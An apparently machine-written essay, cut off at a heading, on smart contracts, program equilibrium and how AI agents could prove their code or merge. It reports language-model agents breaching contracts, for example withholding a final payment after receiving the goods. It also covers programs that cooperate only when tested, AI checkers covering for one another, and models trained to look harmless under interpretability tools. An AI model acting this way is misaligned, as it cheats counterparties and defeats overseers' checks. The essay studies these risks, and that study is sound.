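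Contracts came to digital cash after Nakamoto released Bitcoin in January 2009. Ethereum, a ledger launched in 2015, lets anyone publish a program that holds money and pays it out under fixed rules. According to *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, shared ledgers have made it easier to enforce contracts without turning to the state. This works best when both sides of the deal are on the ledger, as when two people swap currencies or a borrower puts up one currency as security for a loan in another.

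Even then, people may refuse to accept what the program does. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO to take tens of millions of dollars' worth of Ethereum's currency. The program had run exactly as written. Most users switched to an altered ledger that undid the theft, while a minority kept the original, which survives as Ethereum Classic. The users had decided the dispute themselves, and the ledger had split, as b-money's could have.

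### When a deposit makes honesty pay

In Dai's sample contract, Alice sells Bob a solution for 100 units. Suppose that producing it takes Alice work worth 60 units and that it is worth 150 to Bob. If both keep the deal, Alice gains 40 and Bob gains 50. But Alice would save 60 by sending nothing, and Bob would save 100 by not paying. Neither knows who the other is, so without deposits both have a reason to cheat.

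Let *g* be what someone gains by cheating, *D* their deposit, and *p* the probability that they lose the deposit if they cheat. Cheating loses money on average when *pD* > *g*, so no deposit is large enough if *p* is zero. If the system catches every breach, Alice's deposit must be more than 60 and Bob's more than 100. Dai's figures of 1,000 for Alice and 200 for Bob are large enough, and Bob's would still deter him if the system caught just over half of all breaches.

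Bob's payment is easy to check because it happens on the ledger. A program can also check Alice's part if her task is, for example, to factor a number, since it only has to multiply her factors together. But suppose she promised to translate a novel, and Bob complains that the translation is unusable while Alice insists that it is good. They both know who is right, but the ledger contains only their two contradictory signed messages.

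If the program always refunds Bob when he complains, he can keep a good translation for nothing, but if it always pays Alice, she can send gibberish. It could destroy both deposits whenever the two disagree, which would encourage them to settle. But then Bob could demand a refund by threatening a dispute, since he would lose 200 and Alice would lose 1,000.

Deposits need someone to report what happened, and reporters make mistakes. Let *q* be the probability that an honest party loses the deposit anyway. Honesty pays only when (*p* − *q*)*D* > *g*. Larger deposits can't make up for a poor reporter, because an honest party then loses more to mistakes. If the reporter is right nine times in ten, Alice must deposit more than 75 units, and mistakes cost her about 7.5 on average, well below her gain of 40. If the reporter is right six times in ten, she must deposit more than 300 and can expect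 to lose about 120, so she would turn the deal down.

Deposits also exclude people who don't have the money in advance. A borrower who could deposit the full value of a loan would often not need to borrow. Szabo observed in *Credit with Privity* that lending seems to require third parties who track reputations or enforce repayment.

A ledger can enforce transfers of what it holds. For anything else, it depends on a trusted reporter, which blockchain programmers call an oracle. The arbitrator in b-money is one. The 500-unit deposit gives the arbitrator a reason to be honest, but only if someone else can recognise a dishonest ruling, and one of the parties might offer a bribe of more than 500. A vote among several reporters makes bribery more expensive without ruling it out. These reporters are still trusted third parties, but they have less power than a bank. If the program can pay only Alice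 or Bob, a corrupt reporter can send the money to the wrong one but cannot keep it.

### Smart contracts for AI agents

AI agents that trade for users are much like Dai's pseudonyms. Their owners can create and delete them at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes smart contracts as commitment devices, which make a strategic commitment believable. One agent publishes a program that will pay another under stated conditions, and the other reads the program before relying on it.

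More ambitiously, the paper suggests that agents running AI companies could promise not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as others do the same. No ledger records what a company trains, so this promise would need an oracle. According to the paper, smart contracts are inapplicable where there is no reliable digital connection to the facts.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much enforcement would help if it were available, using six language models that played the prisoner's dilemma and three similar games. In a single round without any enforcement mechanism, all except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The models could then propose contracts that set payments according to each player's action, vote for one and decide whether to accept it.

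In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a lone defector must give the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), the models averaged 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.80 with contracts. They did nearly as well, averaging 0.70, when they could let a trusted third-party mediator choose for them.

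*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts in code with contracts in ordinary language. Pairs of agents crossed a board of coloured tiles and often needed each other's chips to reach the goal. Without a contract, they broke 32% of their promises to provide chips for a partner's move, though the rate ranged from 1% to 94% across models. On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with a contract in code that ran automatically, and 46% when a judge model interpreted the agents' conversation.

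This evidence for code over judges is weaker than it seems. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles, and the software carried out the judge's decisions automatically. The difference arose because the agents made fewer additional trades after agreeing in ordinary language. Neither experiment used a real ledger, and in both the game software had a record of every move, much like the all-knowing deity in Szabo's *The God Protocols*.

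In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed the automatic enforcement. Newer models played the customer or supplier in an eleven-week catering contract and were told only to maximise their own gain. Against a partner that kept the contract as long as they did, they broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. They broke it about as often when the terms were easy to meet. One supplier, Claude Opus 5, stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, reasoning that it would lose less money by forfeiting them. In the terms used above, *pD* had fallen below *g*. Telling the models not to breach, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though they often earned much less.

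GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate. As a customer, it typically received all the food and then withheld the last payment. A smart contract could have prevented this by locking up the money at the start, but someone would have had to report that the food had arrived.

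## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

A smart contract gets two strangers to cooperate by changing what they earn, and it often needs someone to report what they did. Game theorists have studied another arrangement, in which each player hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. This arrangement uses no deposits or reports.

Researchers usually study this question using a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose between keeping 1 point (defecting) and giving the other player 3 (cooperating).

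| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 3 each | Alice 0, Bob 4 |
| Alice defects | Alice 4, Bob 0 | 1 each |

Each player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other does, so if both care only about their own points, they both defect and get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Alice and Bob now submit programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's code. Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 all described the same solution, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls it CliqueBot. If both players submit it, they get 3 each. If Bob switches to any other program, Alice's defects and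 he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Tennenholtz showed that programs of this kind can sustain any achievable outcome, including a lopsided one, in which each player gets at least what they could secure if the others tried to punish them. In an interview with Filan (*Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*), the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates and another who cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first averages 1.8 points and the second 3.4. The first player still has no reason to switch programs, because the other program would then always defect and leave them with 1.

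CliqueBot is fragile. If Bob types an extra space, or writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", his program has the same purpose as Alice's but different text, so both defect. Programs that people write independently will almost never match. The writers could list other programs to accept, but only ones they already know about.

Responding to what the other program does would be better, but this is hard for arbitrary code. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored this code and played randomly.

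### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Two programs that each follow the obvious rule of running the other and copying its move will never finish, because each run starts another. Barasz and colleagues instead designed FairBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if a proof exists, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express facts about programs. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it.

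The outcome is much less clear when two FairBots meet, but Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Each FairBot needs a proof about the other, whose move depends on a proof about it, so mutual defection, with both searches failing, seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Slepnev used Löb's theorem, a 1955 result that *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

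By Löb's theorem, if the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, they also prove P. The axioms cannot prove this premise for every statement, but for FairBots it follows from their code. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so cooperates, which makes P true. P is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, and the FairBots cooperate.

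*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) outlines in words why the theorem holds in this case. The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, both programs cooperate."

1. Suppose S is provable. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the axioms can also prove that S is provable. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
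2. The FairBots find that proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if S is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is just what S states, so they amount to a proof of S.
4. S is therefore provable, and by step 3 both programs cooperate.

The axioms are strong enough to carry out all four steps, so a proof exists for the FairBots to find. The FairBots don't have to trace each other's reasoning forever, and they can be written in different programming languages.

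A real computer cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots still cooperate if they consider only proofs under a large enough length limit. Trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that the order doesn't affect the result, so a program that tries the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second.

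### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, earning 3 points when it could have earned 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, and illustrate it with someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated into something more dangerous but did not, so the patient is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting friends, which nobody would do for the virus's sake.

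PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and another PrudentBot both pass the two tests.

For the second test, PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But if Peano arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, including that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot has to assume consistency because Gödel showed that such a system cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

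No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program.

### Simulating the other program

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a large neural network, since it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed ε-grounded FairBot, an agent that only needs to run its opponent's program. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the resulting move.

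When two of these agents meet, each simulation starts another, but at every level there is a probability ε that the chain ends with a program cooperating. Every program further up the chain then copies that move. The chain ends with probability 1, so both players cooperate.

The agent sometimes cooperates with defectors too, so ε must not be too large. The payoffs in the table above are those of Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*. With them, a program that always defects gets 4 points with probability ε and 1 point otherwise, which averages

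4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε.

By cooperating it would get 3. Defection therefore doesn't pay if 1 + 3ε ≤ 3, which means ε ≤ 2/3.

An opponent might instead cooperate with some probability *q*. Cooperating costs it *q* points on average. The ε-grounded agent then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and each time this is worth 3 points to the opponent. The opponent's average is

1 − *q* + 3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

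This increases with *q* as long as ε is below 2/3, so the opponent does best by always cooperating.

A small ε keeps losses to defectors low but requires more computation. On average, two ε-grounded agents run (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations, which is 99 if ε is 1% and one if ε is 50%. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the computation.

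Like FairBot, the agent cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Adding PrudentBot's second test is difficult, because each program would then start two simulations instead of one. If ε is below 1/2, each program starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never end.

Games with three players raise the same problem. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can move 3 points from one of them to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 takes the 8, the others can hold player 2 to 5 points only if player 3 also takes 8 and player 1 moves 3 points from player 2 to player 3. Player 1 therefore has to know who defected first. If player 1's program simulates only player 3, the simulation may show a defection that was really a punishment of player 2.

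Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to pick its place in an imaginary repeated game, then simulates everyone's earlier moves and responds to all of them. The simulated programs receive only the later part of the sequence, which puts them at earlier rounds, so the process ends. The programs can then sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the others could force them down to. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot produce all the equilibria that Tennenholtz found. It is still unknown which ones it can produce.

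### Surprising matches

Oesterheld showed that program equilibrium doesn't require everyone to choose the same type of agent, which makes it much more useful. FairBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded agent all cooperate with one another, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and that PrudentBot tolerates an opponent that occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. For example, FairBot can prove that if it cooperates, the ε-grounded agent will too, since that agent either copies it or cooperates outright. Löb's theorem then applies as if FairBot were playing against a copy of itself. CliqueBot is incompatible with all three.

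Other matches are hard to predict. Critch and colleagues compared DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot with limited proof length, with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. CUPOD gives opponents the benefit of the doubt, yet two CUPODs defect against each other if the proof limit is large enough, by the same argument that makes two DUPOCs cooperate. Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict such a match, and about 95% wrongly expected the search to run out without finding a proof.

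CUPOD's behavior also depends on its limit on proof length. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because a proof that DefectBot defects doesn't fit, but with a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects.

Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They chose a version of arithmetic that treats the labels "cooperate" and "defect" alike, so swapping the labels throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since CUPOD is DUPOC with the labels swapped, the two must make opposite moves. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, so DUPOC must be the one that defects. The proof is part of about 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics, most of which Anthropic's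 Claude models wrote.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight programs, in which those that earned more became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. The outcomes of a few matches depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, so the researchers assumed an answer. When they assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% of the populations still reached full cooperation.

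These programs saw each other's complete code. In further experiments, they generally cooperated less when they knew less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues proved a related result that applies well beyond their eight programs. If each player can always substitute a program that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. For example, if Alice can only test Bob's program on sample inputs, and the program can distinguish her tests from the real game, it can cooperate in the tests and defect in the real game.

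Cooperation is undesirable when several AI systems are supposed to check one another's work, because in that setting it means covering up for each other. A developer who relies on such checks may want the systems to know less about each other.

### Language models as players

FairBot and similar programs are a few lines long, and logicians designed them to be easy to analyse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write less tidy strategies. They asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88% correct when the programs had no comments or meaningful class names, and 84% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

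Stronger models have come out since, but the question was also easier than the one FairBot has to answer, because the partner's behaviour was fixed. The models did not have to reason about a program that was reasoning about them.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, write programs to play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. The agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, each time seeing the opponent's previous code, and the researchers repeated the experiment ten times. They told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

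The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on variants of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit for tat can support cooperation in a repeated game without either program reading the other's code, so this experiment is weak evidence about games played once. In a simulation of evolution based on the scores, both the honest and the deceptive agents could form stable populations in the prisoner's dilemma, while the plain score-maximisers took over in the coin game.

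Glass used strategies written in ordinary English instead of code. In each round, one player, the dictator, either split a sum equally with the other or kept all of it. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both strategies and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Nine strategies played against each other and themselves in both roles.

The winner, Mirror, shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. This is essentially FairBot written in English, and it is just as circular, since two Mirrors could consistently both share or both take. The model's output was that they share, but no theorem guaranteed this, so another model might give a different result. The strategy that always takes came last, just behind the one that always shares.

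The mix of strategies partly explains this ranking. Seven of the nine were conditional, and none of the seven shared with the strategy that always takes, so it had only one strategy to exploit. The judge also made sure that everyone followed their published strategy, whereas a player in the real world could publish Mirror and then keep the money.

### What the idea owes to cryptography

Program equilibrium came from game theory, not cryptography. McAfee and Howard published their versions of the idea before the Cypherpunks list existed. Duclaux and colleagues note that Tennenholtz's motivating example was open-source software. Barasz and colleagues say they were inspired by decision theory, particularly philosophers' alternatives to the standard answers to Newcomb's problem. They cite work on game theory, logic and decision theory, but none on cryptography.

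Paul Christiano, who had called himself a cryptographer a few years earlier, co-wrote the paper, and he and his co-authors thank Wei Dai for comments. They developed the work at a 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Christiano's and Dai's involvement shows that people who knew cryptography took an interest in the problem, but not that cryptography supplied the solution.

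Critch and colleagues share the cypherpunks' interest in agreements that need no enforcer. They imagine two institutions that inspect each other's rules and staff and then sign a "cooperative affidavit", a prediction that both will cooperate. Each already has a policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. The affidavit is not a contract and sets no penalties. Dai's b-money contracts had a similar aim, but they relied on deposits and a community that judged disputes.

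The guarantees also differ. FairBot's protection against exploitation needs no hardness assumption, so even an opponent with unlimited computing power cannot exploit it. But FairBot can cooperate only with programs whose code it can read and analyze, whereas cryptographers often try to let people deal with each other while keeping secrets. The shared random numbers that Cooper and colleagues assume are closer to cryptography, since protocols like Blum's coin flip can generate them between players who distrust each other.

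Program games also depend on a trusted third party, which has to give each program the other's true code and then run exactly what the players submitted. Barasz and colleagues describe this perfectly reliable exchange as artificial. If Bob can show Alice the code of FairBot and then run DefectBot, her proof about FairBot is still valid but doesn't apply to the program Bob runs. To rely on the proof, Alice needs evidence that Bob will run the code she read.

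## How could an AI prove which code it runs?

Critch and colleagues point out that a company can already read another company's bylaws, and one software system can read another's source code. But employees may ignore the bylaws, and a machine may not be running the source code its owner shows to others.

Signatures and hashes don't help Alice much here, because they only establish facts about a message. She needs to establish a physical fact about a machine that Bob controls, namely which program it is running. She could attach a debugger to his processor and copy out the memory, but Bob may have tampered with the connection, and he can replace the program after she leaves.

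She could also run Bob's file on her own computer and check that he behaves the same way. A deceptive program can pass this test by simulating the honest one for as long as that is useful. Simulation takes a little extra computation, so Alice might catch the deception by timing the answers. But she would need to know exactly how fast Bob's hardware is, and Bob could defeat the test with a faster algorithm than she thought possible.

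### Rebuilding an AI while the other side watches

Dai raised the question on the SL4 mailing list on 14 July 2008, in the thread "prove your source code". *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists two follow-ups, "trade or merge?" two days later and "Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers" that September.

Tim Freeman, another participant, proposed a method that avoids inspecting the existing machine. Suppose AI A wants to prove to AI B that A runs program S.

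1. A and B together monitor the construction of a new machine, A′, and both see that it will run S.
2. A gives A′ everything it controls and shuts down.

B now knows which program it is dealing with, because it watched the program being installed. What A's old hardware was running no longer matters. If A wants the same assurance, B has to go through the process too.

Dai noticed that the two AIs could use the same technology to replace themselves with a single machine. They would bargain until they agreed on a program, build one machine to run it, give it their resources and shut down. In 2009 he named the technology "secure joint construction". He explained the idea to a sceptical reader with the example of two people who program a robot together and give it all their property before they die.

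The AIs still have to choose the program. On SL4, Dai had suggested Bayesian aggregation, which combines the beliefs and preferences of several agents into those of one rational agent. He later decided cooperative game theory, which studies deals that the players can enforce, fit better because each AI needs a sufficient reason to merge. Suppose A could get 40 units alone, B could get 10, and together they could get 60. An even split would give A only 30, so A would refuse to merge. A split of 45 and 15 would give each 5 more than it could get alone.

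### "Courts, not bargaining"

In a LessWrong post of 31 July 2009, Dai compared secure joint construction to a court that enforces contracts, except that the AIs would enforce their agreements "without a trusted third party". The phrase is common in cryptography, and Satoshi Nakamoto had used it in the title of the draft he sent Dai eleven months earlier. When a commenter complained that the scheme didn't help AIs reach an agreement, Dai replied that he was "trying to eliminate courts, not bargaining".

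The contracts in b-money had the same purpose, so there is good evidence that Dai brought both the aim and the vocabulary from his cypherpunk years. But the mechanism in Freeman's procedure uses no keys and needs no hardness assumption. Its security comes from watching a physical process, which is closer to what arms inspectors do.

Suppose A and B agree that A would win a war between them with probability 0.9, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would do better than fighting if they rolled a ten-sided die and B surrendered unless it landed on ten. But without enforcement, A can attack after losing the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so B has little reason to accept. If both had already put their armies under a joint machine that enforces the result, the deal would hold.

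### Is merging as powerful as reading code?

Dai conjectured that AIs that can merge securely can achieve any cooperation open to AIs with common knowledge of each other's source code, and vice versa. He reasoned that AIs that know each other's code would probably all adopt the same decision algorithm. Several machines running one algorithm can count as a single distributed machine.

Vladimir Slepnev, who later proved that FairBots cooperate, wanted a version precise enough to program. Dai described a construction service. Each player submits a text, the service builds one machine for each distinct text, and each player can then let a machine make its moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit a program that cooperates if everyone has handed over control and defects otherwise.

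Benja Fallenstein, later a co-author of the FairBot paper, turned the conjecture into a comparison of two games. In the merger game, each player submits a plan that assigns everyone a strategy, along with a fallback strategy for itself. If the plans match, the players carry them out. Otherwise, each plays its fallback. In the code-swapping game, each player submits a program that reads the others. Fallenstein argued that players who swap code can sustain any outcome that players who merge can.

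Slepnev showed the other direction. In both games, the stable outcomes are essentially those Tennenholtz found for program equilibrium, in which every player gets at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to punish it.

Fallenstein then found that code-swapping has an advantage when players can choose at random what to submit, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Suppose Alice and Bob both want an indivisible prize worth 10 points, and the prize is lost unless exactly one of them claims it. If they tossed a fair coin to decide who claims it, each would average 5 points. If each instead decided independently, claiming half the time, exactly one of them would claim it in half the cases, and each would average 2.5.

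To get the coin toss, Alice and Bob submit the same program, except that each includes a randomly chosen number, 0 or 1. The program adds the two numbers and gives the prize to Alice if the sum is even and to Bob if it is odd. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot change the odds. The players' actions now depend on a shared random event, which is called correlated play. As far as Fallenstein could see, the merger game could not enforce correlated play, because its plans gave each player a separate strategy.

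Letting players submit a lottery over joint actions as their plan, such as "toss a coin and give the prize to the winner", fixes this. The two games then have the same stable outcomes. Dai saw no reason a joint machine could not run such a lottery.

Dai found that the code-swapping version works only if the players exchange programs at the same moment, since a player who sees the other's number first can pick a winning one. He concluded that the shared program would need some cryptographic method of generating a random number that neither player could manipulate. Blum's coin flip is one such method, though Blum needed a court in case a player hung up after losing. Here, Alice's program can claim the prize if Bob goes silent.

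The equivalence concerns what perfect versions of the two technologies could achieve, so it doesn't show which is easier to build. Dai preferred to reason about a single machine because a distributed one has to solve problems such as reaching consensus and telling friend from foe. He expected AIs to solve these problems when they needed to. They would need to if they controlled resources too far apart for one machine to manage, because their copies would have to stay in agreement.

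### Who watches the builders?

Freeman's procedure replaces trust in the other AI with trust in one's own observations. The new machine needs chips, and a manufacturer may have put a trap door in them. The instruments that B uses to inspect the chips could also be compromised. If A is much more capable than B, it may know how to hide flaws in ways B has never thought of. Building more of the machine from raw materials in front of both parties would leave them with fewer things to trust, but not none. Dai acknowledged in the 2009 discussion that he was assuming the necessary technology would exist.

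Transferring resources is also risky. If A hands over everything and B holds back, B keeps its own resources and gets a say over A's. Dai proposed writing the joint program so that the machine acts exactly as A would have if B fails to transfer, and as B would have if A fails to. It carries out the compromise only when both have transferred, so neither loses by going first. Another commenter suggested that both sides transfer gradually and visibly, though this doesn't work for things that can't be divided, such as a legal privilege or an obligation to an outsider.

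Dai's safeguard works only if the joint machine can detect that someone has held something back. Suppose B hands over nine factories and hides a tenth, or leaves a copy of itself running elsewhere. The machine would carry out the compromise while B prepared to break it. The deposits in b-money avoided this problem because everyone could see the accounts they came from. AIs would need a complete inventory of each other's computers and other assets, and some proof that those computers run nothing else. The monitoring that *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes for data centres faces the same problem.

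In a later LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that a joint successor only restates the original problem, because two AIs that cannot trust each other to keep a promise must trust each other to build an honest machine, leave it alone and not secretly build a second one. A defender of the idea answered that states already do something similar when they found an organisation such as the United Nations, fund it and watch it closely. The commenter thought the example showed the opposite, since members cooperate with the UN only when it suits them.

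The critic is right that joint construction does not remove the incentive to cheat, but it does change what each side has to check. A can examine one machine in a neutral place before handing anything over, instead of having to predict everything that B will do with hardware that A cannot see. How much this helps depends on how much power ends up in the joint machine. If the original AIs keep enough strength to overpower it, they face the prisoner's dilemma again.

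### What merging would mean for people

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai still expected AIs to merge. He thought they could combine their utility functions, the rules that score how good each outcome is, and so coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than people can. Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace with people under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so working to preserve human legal institutions for the AIs' sake would probably be futile.

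He also saw a difficulty for AI alignment. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI could not easily merge with one that isn't, because the second would have to accept human control over the joint machine. If merging gives AIs a large advantage, the corrigible ones would be at a disadvantage. Hanson found it implausible on its face that AIs would be vastly better at coordination.

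### Knowing the weights is not enough

The 2009 discussion treated an AI as source code that another AI could read and reason about. A modern language model is a fairly short program and billions of numbers, called weights, that the developer sets by training. Alice could receive all of Bob's weights, watch a machine being built with exactly those weights, and still not know what it will do. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a post from February 2023, compares reading an AI's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

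Alice can run the network on any input, but not on all of them. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 fragments long. A network that behaves as promised in every test may fail to do so on an input she never tried, and whoever trained it may have planted that exception deliberately. The weights also do not fully determine the model's behaviour. Two copies of the same model can act differently if they have different instructions, different memories or a different setting for how randomly they choose words, so Alice would have to verify these too.

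This may be enough for a single decision. An agent like Oesterheld's ε-grounded FairBot has to run its opponent but doesn't have to understand it. If Alice knows the weights, the settings and the exact input that Bob's model will receive, she can run the model and see its move. But a joint successor is meant to control everything its makers owned, perhaps for many years, in situations neither of them foresaw. According to the 2023 post, an AI that tests a copy of another AI also has to contain it safely, which may be as hard for AIs as for people.

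Dai suggested that two networks could merge without writing out their goals if each could isolate the part of itself that encodes them. A successor could then pursue a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He thought AIs whose goals could be separated this way would outcompete other AIs. But B would still have to check that the part A had isolated contains A's goals, and the two would probably have to look inside the networks to agree on the weights for the average.

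Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has made this less hopeless than the comparison with MRI scans suggests. By 2026, researchers could find patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, trace parts of the computation behind a particular answer, and change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing those patterns. Alice could use these methods to find some hidden aims that ordinary tests miss. But these methods only partly explain the cases someone has studied, while FairBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do. And if Bob knows which tools Alice will use, he can train his model to look harmless when she uses them.

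People may not need to interpret the network at all. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares networks to people, who can write down a modest part of what they know as computer code. He conjectures that a more intelligent network can extract a larger part of its knowledge. He also describes "vericoding", in which a person writes a formal specification and an AI produces both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The person then needs only a small, simple proof checker. This is no longer far-fetched, since Claude models wrote much of Duclaux and colleagues' computer-checked mathematics.

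Two AIs could use this to build a joint machine that contains neither of their networks. They would write a short program that carries out their agreement, prove what it does, and put the resources under its control. Neither would have to see or understand the other's weights. This suits agreements that are easy to state formally, such as dividing a stock of computers equally. But nobody knows how to write a specification for "act on a fair compromise between our values", and a machine making such judgements would probably need a neural network of its own.

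## When does the power to commit help, and when does it harm?

A smart contract, a FairBot or a jointly built machine would let an AI make promises that others can rely on. In the prisoner's dilemma, such promises help both players. In other games, they help whoever commits first, and they can hurt everyone if two players commit at the same time.

### A promise and a threat

Suppose Alice and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and Alice binds herself to cooperate if Bob does and to defect otherwise. Bob now gets 3 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates, and each gets 2 points more than if both had defected. An unconditional promise to cooperate would have failed, because Bob would get 4 points by defecting.

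In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each must choose whether to swerve.

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 3 each | Alice 1, Bob 4 |
| Alice drives straight | Alice 4, Bob 1 | −10 each |

If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window where Bob can see it, he can only swerve and get 1 or drive straight and get −10. He swerves, and she gets 4. But Bob would like to do the same to her, and if they both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

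Alice may have good reason to take that risk. Suppose she expects Bob to throw out his wheel soon if she doesn't, which would leave her with 1 point. Let *b* be the probability that he has already done it without her noticing. If she throws hers out now, she averages

4(1 − *b*) − 10*b* = 4 − 14*b*.

This is more than 1 when *b* is below 3/14, so she should accept up to a 21% chance of a crash. Bob can reason the same way. A cryptographic commitment wouldn't help either of them, because it would hide the missing wheel until it was too late to swerve.

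The prisoner's dilemma has a similar problem once players can make any conditional promise they like. Both players prefer even a lopsided deal to mutual defection, so they compete to set the terms. In Oesterheld's example of such a deal, one player cooperates only 60% of the time.

### Commitment races

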